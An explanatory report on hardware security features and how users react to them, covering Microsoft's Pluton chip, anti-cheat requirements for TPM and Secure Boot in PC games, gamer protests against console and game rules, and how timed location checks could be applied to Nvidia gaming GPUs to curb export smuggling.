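In July 2022 Garrett found that his new ThinkPad Z13 would not start Linux from a USB stick. Some people blamed the laptop's Pluton chip. But Lenovo had shipped the laptop with Pluton turned off, and Sakib says Pluton does not control which operating system a PC runs.

The cause was a change to Secure Boot. Microsoft signs Windows with one key and other companies' startup programs, including the shim that starts most versions of Linux, with another. The Z13's firmware did not accept the second key by default. Garrett said this brought "no security benefit" and made it harder for people to run the operating system they wanted, according to OMG! Linux's *Lenovo’s New AMD ThinkPads Only Boot Windows by Default*. He was plainly right about the difficulty but may have overstated the lack of security benefit, since firmware that accepts fewer signed programs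 gives an attacker fewer to exploit.

Lenovo explained in a guide for Linux users that from 2022 Microsoft required this default on Secured-core PCs, a category with extra protection against firmware attacks. A poster on the Fedora mailing list (2022) pointed out that ordinary Windows certification was separate and still left the second key on. Owners of the affected ThinkPads could change one firmware setting to accept the key, then start Linux with Secure Boot still on. OMG! Linux's *Phew, You CAN Use Secure Boot Linux on New Lenovo ThinkPads* welcomed the setting but called the extra step unfair. The complaint led to an explanation and publicity for the workaround, but no reported change to Microsoft's rule.

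### How Pluton spread

Microsoft found a better way to persuade PC makers in 2024, when it introduced Copilot+ PCs, a class of computers it promotes for AI features. Microsoft said in *New Windows 11 features strengthen security to address evolving cyberthreat landscape* (2024) that all of them, including home models, would be Secured-core PCs with Pluton on by default. If the 2022 Secure Boot rule still applies to them, anyone who wants to run Linux on one must first change the same setting as on Garrett's ThinkPad.

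Chipmakers wanted their processors in the heavily advertised Copilot+ PCs, and heise online describes Pluton as a condition of the Copilot+ label. Intel had said that it would offer Pluton "as a choice", but it built the necessary hardware into the Core Ultra 200V, its processor for the first Intel-based Copilot+ PCs. The condition gave Intel a stronger reason to include Pluton without requiring it to abandon vPro or admit that its own TPM was inferior.

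Microsoft's current list covers processors from all three companies, which provide Pluton in different ways.

| Chipmaker | Processors with Pluton | How they provide it |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Ryzen 6000, 7000, 8000 and 9000 series; Ryzen AI series | Pluton hardware beside AMD's own security processor |
| Intel | Core Ultra 200V; Core Ultra Series 3; Core Series 3 | Intel's Partner Security Engine, isolated from the main cores |
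| Qualcomm | Snapdragon 8cx Gen 3; Snapdragon X series | Secure programs on Qualcomm's own security processor |

Dell has changed course too. Its May 2025 support page, *Pluton Security Processor Details are not Displayed in Windows Settings*, lists seven laptop models with Pluton, five of them from the Dell Pro business range. It does not give Pluton's default setting on those models.

Neither the processor list nor Sakib's account includes figures for how many PCs have Pluton or use it. A PC with a listed processor may ship with Pluton turned off, as the 2022 ThinkPads did. Pluton is widely available in new PCs, but its use is known less precisely than the TPM's.

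### Can owners turn it off?

In its announcements, Microsoft says that Copilot+ PCs have Pluton on by default, but not that owners must leave it on. The PC maker decides whether the firmware menu includes an option to turn it off. Garrett's ThinkPad had an effective off switch, but Copilot+ PCs may not all have one.

A menu that lets the owner choose another TPM may leave Pluton running. In 2025 Sakib announced a Windows feature that would let programs store keys in Pluton even on a PC that uses a different TPM. Microsoft's tools for managing company logins and devices were to be among the first to use it. An owner who wants to avoid Pluton would therefore need a setting that disables it completely.

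Pluton drew much less criticism when it arrived in home PCs than when it appeared in the first ThinkPads. Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Major Security Push for Windows 11* treated the PC makers' agreement as perhaps the most impressive part of Microsoft's 2024 announcement. Sakib's post drew two comments, one of which called Pluton a way for Microsoft to load "signed malware". Neither kind of reaction amounts to a boycott or a loss of sales. Many buyers also had little chance to notice Pluton, because the security settings in Windows did not show its details until 2025 at the earliest, according to Dell's support page.

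The worst predictions have not come true yet. In the 2022 Hacker News discussion, one participant thought that within about five years governments might make internet providers block PCs that could not attest. Another expected it to take at least 15 years for many websites to require attestation. Almost five years later, home internet connections still work without attestation.

### The companies between the designer and the owner

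Pluton reached few users in 2022 because PC makers controlled its default setting, just as IBM could disable the Pentium III's serial number against Intel's advice. PC makers had reason to be cautious, since they pay for support calls and returns, while Microsoft gained most from a common security processor. Owners who disliked Pluton benefited from this caution without having to organize. But this protection depended on the PC makers' interests, and it weakened once Microsoft tied Pluton to a label that helped them sell laptops.

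Nvidia also relies on other companies, such as Asus and MSI, to build and sell most GeForce cards. They would be less able to resist a new feature than Lenovo was, because Lenovo could use another TPM in a ThinkPad, while a GeForce card cannot work without Nvidia's GPU and the firmware that Nvidia signs for it. If Nvidia put a location feature in the GPU or its firmware, a card maker could turn it off only if Nvidia provided a setting, and a legal requirement could forbid Nvidia from providing one.

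## What have PC gamers accepted and refused, and do their protests cost sales?

PC gamers accept stricter hardware checks from game publishers than most people face from their bank. Several popular online games won't run normally on a PC without a TPM or Secure Boot, and Call of Duty also uses remote attestation. Players complained about these checks, but the publishers kept them. Other protests worked. Gamers got Sony to drop an account requirement within days in 2024, and in 2013 they helped persuade Microsoft to abandon a daily online check for the Xbox One. There is little evidence that either protest cost the company many sales.

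### What the games check

A cheat program may aim for the player or show opponents through walls, and one cheater can spoil a match for everyone else. Many cheats run with the same privileges as Windows itself, so a game that relies on Windows to detect them may get false information. Riot Games, the developer of Valorant and League of Legends, responded with Vanguard, anti-cheat software that includes a component with the same privileges. When Valorant launched in 2020, that component started with Windows and stayed loaded even when no one was playing.

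Riot began using the TPM as soon as Windows 11 made it common. Before Windows 11 was released, Sims reported in *Valorant's anti-cheat system requires TPM 2.0 and secure boot on Windows 11* that some people testing the operating system could not start the game. Riot Games' *Troubleshooting the VAN 9001, VAN 9003, or VAN 9090 Error* confirms that Valorant requires TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot on Windows 11. Riot may require further settings, listed in its *Vanguard Restrictions*, if it judges a PC too open to cheating.

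In May 2024 Riot extended Vanguard to League of Legends, a free game released in 2009. Vanguard required a TPM on Windows 11 but not Secure Boot, because many League players had older PCs. In */dev*, a post on the game's website, mirageofpenguins gave two reasons for the TPM rule. The TPM helps Vanguard decide which other software to trust and, more importantly, identifies the machine. A banned cheater could buy a new account for about two dollars but could not easily change the PC's TPM.

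Phillip Koskinas, who leads Riot's anti-cheat work, explains in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* that Riot can ban a TPM's unique endorsement key. If the TPM is inside the main processor, the cheater would have to replace the processor. Riot therefore uses the TPM to recognize a machine whose owner has taken a new name, much as privacy groups feared websites would use the Pentium III's serial number. But Riot does this only for its own games, and most players want banned cheaters to stay out.

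Battlefield 6, which Electronic Arts (EA) published in October 2025, requires Secure Boot. Call of Duty: Black Ops 7, which Activision published a month later, requires Secure Boot and a TPM. It also uses remote attestation, in which Microsoft's Azure servers verify the result of the check. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) explains that software on a player's PC can falsify a check that runs only on that PC. In Windows Central's *Like Battlefield 6, Call of Duty Has Announced the Roll Out*, Activision says that the checks report only whether the PC passed.

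Activision extended the requirement to Warzone, its free Call of Duty game, in December 2025. In June 2026, its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) announced new consequences for failing attestation. A player whose PC fails can use only one set of matches in each game and cannot play against people whose PCs pass. If one member of a group fails, these restrictions apply to the whole group. Someone who doesn't mind losing access may still comply so that friends can play without restrictions.

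Schoen warned of this kind of exclusion in 2003. Activision can now enforce it because nearly all its PC customers can pass.

### How many players did the checks shut out?

Riot published the most detailed figures, which appear in PC Gamer's *'We have not confirmed any instance of Vanguard bricking anyone's hardware'*. Riot said that about 0.7 percent of League players had bypassed Microsoft's TPM rule when they installed Windows 11 and now had to turn the TPM on to keep playing. Fewer than 0.03 percent had reported problems with Vanguard, although some said it had left their PCs unable to start. Riot attributed a few of these cases to firmware settings that players had changed to meet its new rule.

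Tom's Hardware's *League of Legends adds unpopular TPM 2.0 requirement* (2024) put the number of active players at over 133 million in 30 days, so even 0.7 percent of them would be about 930,000 people. The number affected was probably lower, because Tencent runs the game in China with its own anti-cheat software. Most of them could fix the problem by changing a setting, but one player told Riot that the only choices were to go back to Windows 10 or buy a new PC. Riot replied that Windows 11 users needed a TPM.

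In a post titled *Battlefield 6*, EA community manager EA_Leeuw reports that the share of players with Secure Boot on rose from 62.5 to 92.5 percent during the game's public test in August 2025. A month after launch, 1.5 percent of PC players still couldn't turn it on. The rise during the test suggests that most people will change a firmware setting to play a game they want. It may overstate their willingness, since players who refused and left would also have raised the percentage. Neither figure counts people who read the requirements and never tried the game.

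Activision has said that few PCs fail its checks, but not how many. Before the Black Ops 7 launch, Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025) told players that most would not need to change anything. But remote attestation can fail on an honest player's PC. Activision warned in September 2025 that remote attestation might require newer firmware than a local check, and in 2026 it said that some versions of AMD's TPM software caused errors. Activision can report such faults, but only the manufacturer can fix them.

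Linux users have no setting they can change to play these games. Riot never officially supported League on Linux, but people had found a way to run it there until Vanguard blocked them. Koskinas counted just over 800 Linux users on a single day in April 2024 and decided that admitting them was not worth the risk of cheating. TechSpot noted that the rules for Battlefield 6 and Black Ops 7 effectively restrict both games to Windows, which also excludes the Steam Deck, a popular handheld PC that runs Linux. Valve, which runs Steam and makes the Steam Deck, found that about 3 percent of Steam users were on Linux in October 2025. Publishers can lose a group that small without much harm to sales, even if its members object most strongly.

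### Do the checks reduce cheating?

The publishers say cheating has fallen, with the largest change in League. Before Vanguard arrived, Koskinas reported that as many as 1 in 15 games worldwide included a cheater or a bot (an automated player), and 1 in 5 in some regions. About three months after the launch, mirageofpenguins reported cheaters in only 1 in 200 ranked games, which count toward a player's standing. Bot play fell from more than a million hours a day to under 5,000.

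These figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the earlier ones include bots and the later one covers only cheating in ranked games. The fall in bot hours is too large for a change of definition to explain. But the fall was the effect of Vanguard as a whole, and many bots stopped simply because they weren't running it. Riot has not estimated how much cheating the TPM rule alone prevented.

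EA reported that the share of matches without a cheater rose from 93.1 percent at the start of the Battlefield 6 test to nearly 98 percent at the end, and was about 98 percent in the week after launch. According to later figures in heise online's *"Battlefield 6": EA Satisfied with Fight Against Cheaters*, the share of matches affected by cheaters stayed below 4 percent. Activision said that nearly 99 percent of games in its own test were free of cheaters. These are all the publishers' own estimates, and they don't include undetected cheats.

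Secure Boot did not keep all cheaters out. Checkpoint Gaming's *Cheaters plague Battlefield 6 Open Beta despite new Secure Boot protections* (2025) described clips of suspected cheating from the first days of the test. EA had already blocked 330,000 attempts to cheat or tamper with the game, and players had sent in over 100,000 reports. The test still drew more than 300,000 simultaneous players on Steam. Christian Buhl, the game's technical director, said in PC Gamer's *Man, I wish we didn't have to turn on Secure Boot* that he too wished the requirement weren't necessary, but he kept it.

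Riot made its first large concession in June 2026, when it let Vanguard run only while a Riot game is open. To qualify, a PC needs a recent version of Windows 11, a TPM, Secure Boot and three other protections. Windows then records every driver in the TPM, so Vanguard can check afterward what ran while it was off. Players who disliked having Vanguard always running could avoid that by accepting more attestation.

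Koskinas said about 34 percent of players already qualified and about 3 percent lacked the hardware. That leaves roughly 63 percent who would have to change at least one setting. Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard finally drops its controversial always-on requirement for anti-cheat* (2026) noted that some of the protections slightly reduce frame rates, so many gamers leave them off. Of two readers who commented, one called the requirements absurd and the other defended them as ordinary security features.

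### The Xbox One's daily check

The Xbox One dispute involved console players rather than PC gamers, though many people are both. According to a business-school case study by Roese and Meagher, a website reported in April 2013 that Microsoft's next console would need a constant internet connection. This alarmed players partly because a new version of the city-building game SimCity, which had the same requirement, had just launched disastrously.

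Microsoft (2013) published the actual terms on June 6. Owners could play offline for up to 24 hours on their main console, or one hour on someone else's. After that, no game would run until the console reconnected, though films would still play. The check let Microsoft see whether the owner had sold a game or given it away. In return, owners could install their games, put the discs away and play their whole library on any Xbox One.

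Sony responded four days later by promising that its PlayStation 4 would need no online check and would not restrict used games (GamesBeat, *Sony's Tretton*, 2013). The PlayStation would also cost $399, compared with $499 for the Xbox (GamesIndustry.biz, *PS4 $399, no used game restrictions*).

On June 19, Microsoft withdrew both the daily check and the limits on used games, 13 days after publishing the terms (Microsoft, 2013). It also withdrew the new ways to share games, and players again had to keep the disc in the console. *Microsoft Xbox the damage has been done* (Gaudiosi, 2013) attributed the reversal to fierce online criticism. Sony's offer probably mattered at least as much, since it gave critics a similar console to buy instead. The Microsoft console was also still five months from going on sale, so the company could change the terms without altering a product that people already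 owned.

### The Helldivers 2 account rule

Helldivers 2, a cooperative shooter published by Sony, came out in February 2024. Sony had planned to require PC players to link a PlayStation Network account, but the developer, Arrowhead, suspended the requirement at launch because its servers were overloaded. On May 3 Sony announced it would enforce the requirement. New players would need to link an account from May 6, and existing players would have to start linking one on May 30. Windows Central's *'Helldivers 2' in review bombing uproar* (2024) gives June 4 as the final deadline.

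Some Helldivers 2 owners could not link the PlayStation Network account Sony required, because the network was not available in many of the countries where people had bought the game. The FPS Review's *Sony Backtracks on Its Helldivers 2 PSN Account Linking Requirement Following Backlash* (2024) describes players in those countries asking for refunds. It also reports claims that Sony had quietly changed a support page that once said PC players would not need an account. Sony then took the game off sale in 177 countries and territories.

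After Sony announced that Helldivers 2 players on Steam would have to link a PSN account, players posted more than 250,000 negative reviews on Steam by GosuGamers' count, though other outlets gave lower figures. Game Informer's *PlayStation walks back Helldivers 2 changes PSN account linking no longer required* (2024) reports that the game's recent reviews fell to "Mostly Negative". Sony dropped the plan on May 6, about three days after announcing it. The reviews soon began to recover, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Helldivers 2 drops PSN account linking requirement for Steam players*.

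No rival offer was involved, and Sony had little to lose by giving way, because the game had run for three months without the rule. The company still required an account for the PC version of God of War Ragnarök that September. In January 2025 it made accounts optional in several of its PC games but offered in-game rewards to players who signed in.

### The login in GeForce Experience

Nvidia's GeForce Experience was a free program that updated graphics drivers, adjusted game settings and recorded play. From version 3.0, released in September 2016, users had to sign in with an account. Many complained that updating a driver should not require a name and password. AMD's equivalent program needed no account.

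Nvidia kept the login for more than seven years. In February 2024 it released a test version of a replacement, the Nvidia app, which made signing in optional, and the finished app came out that November. The complaints may have influenced the new design, but they did not force a quick change. Nvidia was under little pressure to remove the login because owners could easily avoid it by downloading drivers from Nvidia's website, and their cards worked normally without the program.

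### A restriction aimed at someone else

Nvidia's mining limiter is the closest precedent for a restriction built into gaming cards but aimed at people other than gamers. In early 2021 graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid miners for doing calculations. That February Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia said that the driver, the chip and its firmware checked one another so that owners could not remove the limit. In May it extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, but not to cards people already owned.

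Nvidia told gamers the limiter would leave more cards for them. Many liked the aim but doubted the limiter would work. Some also suspected a commercial motive, because Nvidia had introduced separate mining cards at the same time. Those cards had no display outputs, so miners couldn't later resell them to gamers. Gamers who mined when they weren't playing lost some income, but there was no sizeable boycott. The most aggressive demand to remove the limiter came in 2022 from criminals who had broken into Nvidia's network and threatened to publish stolen files.

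The limiter did not end the shortage, and cards sold well above their list prices for most of the following year. Miners also found ways to recover much of the lost speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and a driver released the next month reportedly removed the limit. Nvidia therefore dropped the limiter when it no longer had a purpose, not because gamers objected.

This shows that gamers will tolerate a restriction in the GPU itself when it hardly affects them and may help them buy a card. It is weaker evidence of how they would react to identification, because the limiter recognized a type of calculation, worked entirely inside the PC and reported nothing about the owner. The case also provides no useful evidence about sales, because Nvidia could sell every card it made during the shortage.

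### Do protests cost sales?

The evidence that the gaming disputes reduced sales is weak. Microsoft told Brazil's competition regulator in 2022 that Sony had sold more than twice as many PlayStation 4s as Microsoft had Xbox Ones. Some buyers may have remembered the daily check, but Microsoft had dropped it before the console went on sale, and the Xbox cost $100 more at launch. In the Helldivers dispute, the clearest loss of sales came from Sony's decision to stop selling the game in 177 countries and territories. Sony said it had sold about 12 million copies on PC and PlayStation by early May, so even 250,000 negative reviews would equal only about 2 percent of copies sold.

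An older case suggests that some gamers protest and buy anyway. In 2009, PC players called for a boycott of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 because it would not let them run their own game servers. On release day, someone posted a screenshot of a Steam boycott group in which many of the members shown were playing the game. The screenshot does not show how many others stayed away. Activision said it sold about 4.7 million copies across all platforms in North America and Britain on the first day.

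Companies can give way without losing many sales. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts that American national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. His *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew a lot of press coverage and when their reputation had already been declining. About a quarter of boycotts with national coverage won some concession. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), which covered 133 boycotts from the same years, linked each day of national coverage to a fall of nearly 1 percent in the company's share price.

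King's sample leaves out boycotts that no national newspaper reported, and those probably failed more often. His results fit the Helldivers case, in which Sony gave way after a few days of very bad publicity. They fit Riot less well, because Riot said it would not reopen the decision even though Vanguard also had a poor reputation and plenty of coverage.

Studies of shopping data show that sales can rise or fall after calls for a boycott. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) examined purchases of Goya foods after the company's chief executive praised President Trump in 2020. Boycott calls dominated social media, but sales rose by 22 percent because supporters bought more, and the effect disappeared within three weeks. The same researchers found that Bud Light beer sales were about 28 percent lower over the first three months of the 2023 boycott.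 That result probably overstates how much gamers could reduce Nvidia's sales, because a beer drinker can switch to a similar brand at the same price on the next shopping trip, while someone who buys a graphics card does so only every few years and has fewer alternatives.

### Stated privacy concern and default settings

The research on privacy also finds a gap between what people say and what they do. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave mall shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 gift card whose purchases the researchers could link to the shopper's name. The shoppers could then switch to the other card. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52 percent kept it, giving up $2 for privacy. Of those who started with the $12 card, only about 10 percent switched.

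Both groups faced the same choice and differed only in their starting point. Many people will keep privacy they already have but few will pay to get it back, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to privacy. Players may have fought the Helldivers account rule partly because they had been playing without an account for three months.

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse found a similar effect in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002). They asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. When people had to tick a box to be contacted, about 48 percent agreed. When they had to tick a box to avoid being contacted, about 96 percent left it blank. A review by Jachimowicz and colleagues, *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), pooled 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants. The average effect was fairly large, but the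 size varied a lot between studies, and a few found no effect or the opposite one.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that accepting one risk in one situation doesn't reveal how much a person values privacy in general. A gift card or a survey list is also a much smaller matter than a chip that reports its location. These studies are better evidence that people keep default settings than that they would accept any particular feature.

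The games show the same pattern. More than a third of the people in EA's test had Secure Boot off before the game required it, and most of them apparently then turned it on. When Riot introduced its optional mode, the share of players who qualified was growing by only one to two percentage points a month. At that rate, the 30-point rise that EA saw during its test would take 15 to 30 months. The comparison is rough because Riot's mode requires more settings, but players change their settings much faster when they have to.

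### Does a benefit to players explain the difference?

| Case | Benefit the company claimed for players | When the rule arrived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard in League of Legends | Fewer cheaters and bots | 15 years after release | Kept, with an optional lighter mode after two years |
| Battlefield 6 and Black Ops 7 | Fewer cheaters | Before release | Kept |
| Xbox One | Playing games on any console without discs | Five months before release | Dropped after 13 days |
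| Helldivers 2 | Protection from abusive players | Three months after release | Dropped after about three days |
| GeForce Experience | Easy updates, recording and giveaways | In an update to existing software | Dropped after more than seven years |
| Mining limiter | More cards for gamers | On new cards only | Dropped after about 20 months, when Ethereum mining had ended |

Benefits to players explain part of the difference. Every player in a match gains if cheaters stay out, and players can see the result. Sony also claimed that linked accounts would benefit Helldivers 2 players by helping it ban people who abused others. But the game had already succeeded without linked accounts, so few players believed they needed the protection. The Xbox One offered a convenience that some owners later missed, but it took away the freedom to play offline and to resell games as before. A benefit seems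 to help only if players want it more than what they lose.

Timing only partly explains which rules players accept. Riot imposed its rule on people who had played League for years, and Microsoft's plan failed before anyone had bought the console. Still, a rule is easier to enforce if it exists before anyone buys the game, as EA's and Activision's did.

How much each company would lose by backing down probably matters more. Sony could return to an arrangement that already worked, and Microsoft could change its terms before the launch. Riot would have had to let cheaters back into a game that depends on fair competition. Riot's TPM rule also required changes from less than 1 percent of players, while Sony's would have applied to every PC player and shut out whole countries. Helldivers players had paid for their game and could demand refunds, whereas League is free.

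Six cases are too few to separate these causes, especially since the popular rules were often the ones that affected few people and were expensive to drop. The GeForce Experience login is one reason not to rely on the benefit alone as an explanation. It gave players little they could not have had without a login, but it lasted longer than any other rule a company later withdrew, because anyone who disliked it could ignore the program and keep using the card.

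## How would location checks or attestation work on a gaming GPU at home?

Nvidia already runs a service that checks the identity and rough location of data center GPUs. A version for gaming cards would need a signing key in each card and nearby servers to time its replies. The check could show that a card in Seattle is not in Beijing. It would be much less useful near China's borders, and owners whose cards were wrongly flagged would have no compliance department to resolve the error.

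### What data center GPUs can already prove

Each of Nvidia's recent data center GPUs contains a device key, a unique signing key with a certificate from Nvidia, much like a TPM's endorsement key. One use is confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that operates the machine. For example, before sending patient records to a rented GPU, a hospital can demand signed proof that the chip is genuine and runs unaltered firmware.

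Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data centers, builds on the same technology. As Nvidia describes it, the operator installs a small program on each server. The program collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings, which the GPU signs. Nvidia's attestation service compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the operator requests it. These measurements are easier to verify than a TPM's because Nvidia builds the GPU's firmware, while a PC's startup software comes from many companies.

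The agent mostly reports data unrelated to location, such as power use, temperature, workload, hardware errors and software versions. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the service keeps its data for 365 days unless the operator chooses another period. The agent cannot change the GPU's settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so customers can see what it sends.

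According to the guide, an operator can also assign each machine to a "compute zone", such as a data center, a state or a country. An operator who had diverted a server could leave the old label in place. Timing gives more independent evidence. In The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, an Nvidia official says the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers would give a sense of a chip's location, about as well as other internet services can.

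Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two newest GPU generations it supports. GPUs from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can join the service without attestation. Hopper chips can evidently sign a reply, though, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of timed location checks on H100s.

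### From an option to a requirement

In December 2025, Nvidia called the service "opt-in" and said customers would install it themselves. It added that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service was generally available by May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. Commercial pressure to join followed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

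On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. The service lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. It already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the changes were a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

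*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that Nvidia did not specify a start date, a list of GPU models or a penalty for refusing. The list of models matters because a neocloud with only H100s could run the service without supplying any signed proof of identity.

Nvidia's statement of December 2025 can still be literally true, since the hardware only signs replies and software works out the location. But the service went from optional to compulsory for neoclouds in less than a year. That gives gamers a reason to doubt that an optional check would stay optional, although Nvidia may not treat them like neoclouds, which are businesses that expect export audits.

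### What GeForce cards have and lack

Nvidia's driver software can already report a unique number for each GeForce card. Like the Pentium III's serial number, this number is easy to fake.

Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence only for data center GPUs, not GeForce cards. Its installation instructions call for the data center driver on Linux, while most gaming PCs run Windows. The GeForce RTX 50 series also belongs to the Blackwell generation, but the shared name doesn't necessarily mean that a gaming card has the same device key, certificate and signing function, and Nvidia's documents on the service don't establish whether it does.

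How soon location checks or attestation could reach gaming GPUs depends on whether GeForce chips already contain a suitable key. If they do, Nvidia could perhaps activate the feature with an update. If they don't, only new cards could have it, because an update can't add a key securely. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says in *The Chip Security Act* that location checks need only a software update. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, also expects the update to take little work. Both are discussing AI chips, so their estimates may not apply to gaming cards.

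Nvidia would also have to choose where to put the software that relays messages between the card and the server. Owners could skip an optional program, as many skipped GeForce Experience. Software built into the driver would be harder to avoid, because new games often need a recent driver. A firmware check would be the hardest to remove, but it would still need the PC's internet connection.

Attestation could have side effects unrelated to exports. For example, some enthusiasts load another model's firmware to raise their card's power limit, and a signed report could reveal this to a manufacturer deciding whether to honor a warranty.

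### How a timed reply limits distance

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the card a nonce, the card signs it, and the server measures the time t, in milliseconds, until the reply arrives. The signal must travel the distance d, in kilometers, twice:

2d ≤ 200t, so d ≤ 100t

Suppose a gaming PC in Seattle replies to a nearby server in 15 ms. The card must be within 1,500 km of that server, which rules out all of Asia. A reply from Beijing, about 8,700 km from Seattle, would take at least 87 ms.

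A timed check also defeats forwarding, which could have beaten plain attestation in the Super Micro case, because a forwarded message still takes time to travel. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a Singapore server could not get a reply from there over fiber in less than 45 ms.

Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious checker would allow for radio and satellite links by using a radius of 150t km instead of 100t km. The Seattle card's radius would then grow to 2,250 km, which still doesn't reach Asia.

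A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence", because whoever controls the machine can add delay but cannot make the signal travel faster. If the Seattle card took 100 ms to reply, it could be in Beijing or at home on a bad connection. Strong evidence that a card is near China requires a fast reply to a server there. For example, a reply to a Hong Kong server within 3 ms would place the card within 300 km of Hong Kong. A smuggler could delay the replies to make a card look like a legitimate one with a poor connection.

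Short distances are harder to resolve. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are about 30 km apart, so telling them apart by this method would require a reply within 0.3 ms, but a home connection usually needs several milliseconds just to cross the internet provider's local network. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so confusing these two cities wouldn't affect enforcement, but a similar problem would arise with South Korea. A card that replies to a Seoul server in 15 ms could be in Seoul, Beijing or Shanghai. Part of the Chinese coast is less than 400 km from Seoul, so ruling out all of China would require a reply in under 4 ms.

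Adding servers can narrow the area. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) explains that each server's measurement draws a circle on the map and that the chip must be where the circles overlap. But a distant server helps little: if one in London gets the Seattle card's reply after 150 ms, its circle has a radius of 15,000 km and covers most of the planet. Signing time also enlarges the circle, because the server cannot distinguish it from travel time. Taking 5 ms to sign adds 500 km to the radius.

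These checks assume that nobody has copied the card's key. Someone with a copy could answer from a PC beside the server while the real card worked in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that an adversary with physical access might extract the key. They propose recognizing each GPU by small physical differences instead, and their method correctly re-identified up to 100 percent of GPUs in small tests. Gaming cards are cheap enough to take apart for practice, but each extracted key is also worth less. If extracting each key cost $5,000 in laboratory time, doing so for a $1,999 RTX 5090 would not be worthwhile unless the card's black-market price were far higher.

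### Why 50 miles is a data center figure

Advocates of location checks cite much better precision than the Seattle example gives. The CAIS Action Fund says that timing can place a chip within about 50 miles. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles, so half of the estimates are worse. Voltgrid News reports a best-case figure of about 20 miles from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

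To guarantee that a chip was within 50 miles (about 80 km), a server would need a reply within 0.8 ms. The advocates' figures therefore probably describe estimates. The checker learns how delay usually relates to distance on a network, then infers the chip's most likely position. An estimate can be much more precise than the physical limit, but it can also be wrong. GeoComply, which sells location technology and supports the bill, accepts that indirect cables, congestion and a data center's internal network all make a chip look farther away than it is.

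Location estimates work best when network delays are stable. A data center has a fixed address and a wired connection, so the checker can learn its normal delays. A home's delays can change whenever someone starts a download or moves the router. The figures for data centers therefore probably don't hold for homes, although the checker could usually identify the right continent easily.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists building satellite positioning into the chip as another approach. Transformer notes that GPS signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. Reception might be better in a bedroom, but the card would need an antenna, and a position accurate to a few meters would reveal where the owner lives.

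### What changes in a home

Wi-Fi interference, a busy network and a PC working hard on a game might together add 10 ms of delay to a home connection, which would add 1,000 km to the circle's radius. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a fixed allowance for congestion causes errors because congestion keeps changing. A checker can reduce the problem by sending many challenges and keeping only the fastest reply, since interference never makes a reply arrive early.

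Repeating the check doesn't help when every reply is delayed. Some players use a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through another city or country. Others get their internet from a satellite about 36,000 km above the equator. The challenge and the reply must each travel up to the satellite and back down, which takes nearly half a second in total. Any reply slower than 200 ms reveals nothing about location, because in that time a signal could reach the farthest point on Earth, about 20,000 km away, and return.

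Many PCs are offline for long periods, and many games need no connection. The CAIS Action Fund says that for data centers cut off from the internet, the Chip Security Act would accept on-site audits or certifications by an American-headquartered company that controls the chips. A household can't offer either. Treating missed check-ins as failures would penalize people who play offline, but if they were ignored, a smuggler could evade the check by disconnecting the card, which can run an AI model without the internet.

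A location check can also place a card correctly but lead to a wrong conclusion about why it is there. A student may take a gaming laptop to Shanghai for a semester. Card makers also assemble and repair many graphics cards in China, so a genuine reply from there may come from a factory or service center.

Resale makes it unclear who is responsible for a card. An owner in Ohio might sell one online to a stranger who ships it abroad, and any registration would still carry the first owner's name. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen recommend that a single body know each chip's intended location, even when the chip changes hands. Gaming cards have no intended location, and keeping one on file would mean registering every private sale and gift. A less intrusive system would check only whether the card was outside China. It would not need the owner's name or the place of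 sale, but investigators could not use it to find out who had sold a missing card.

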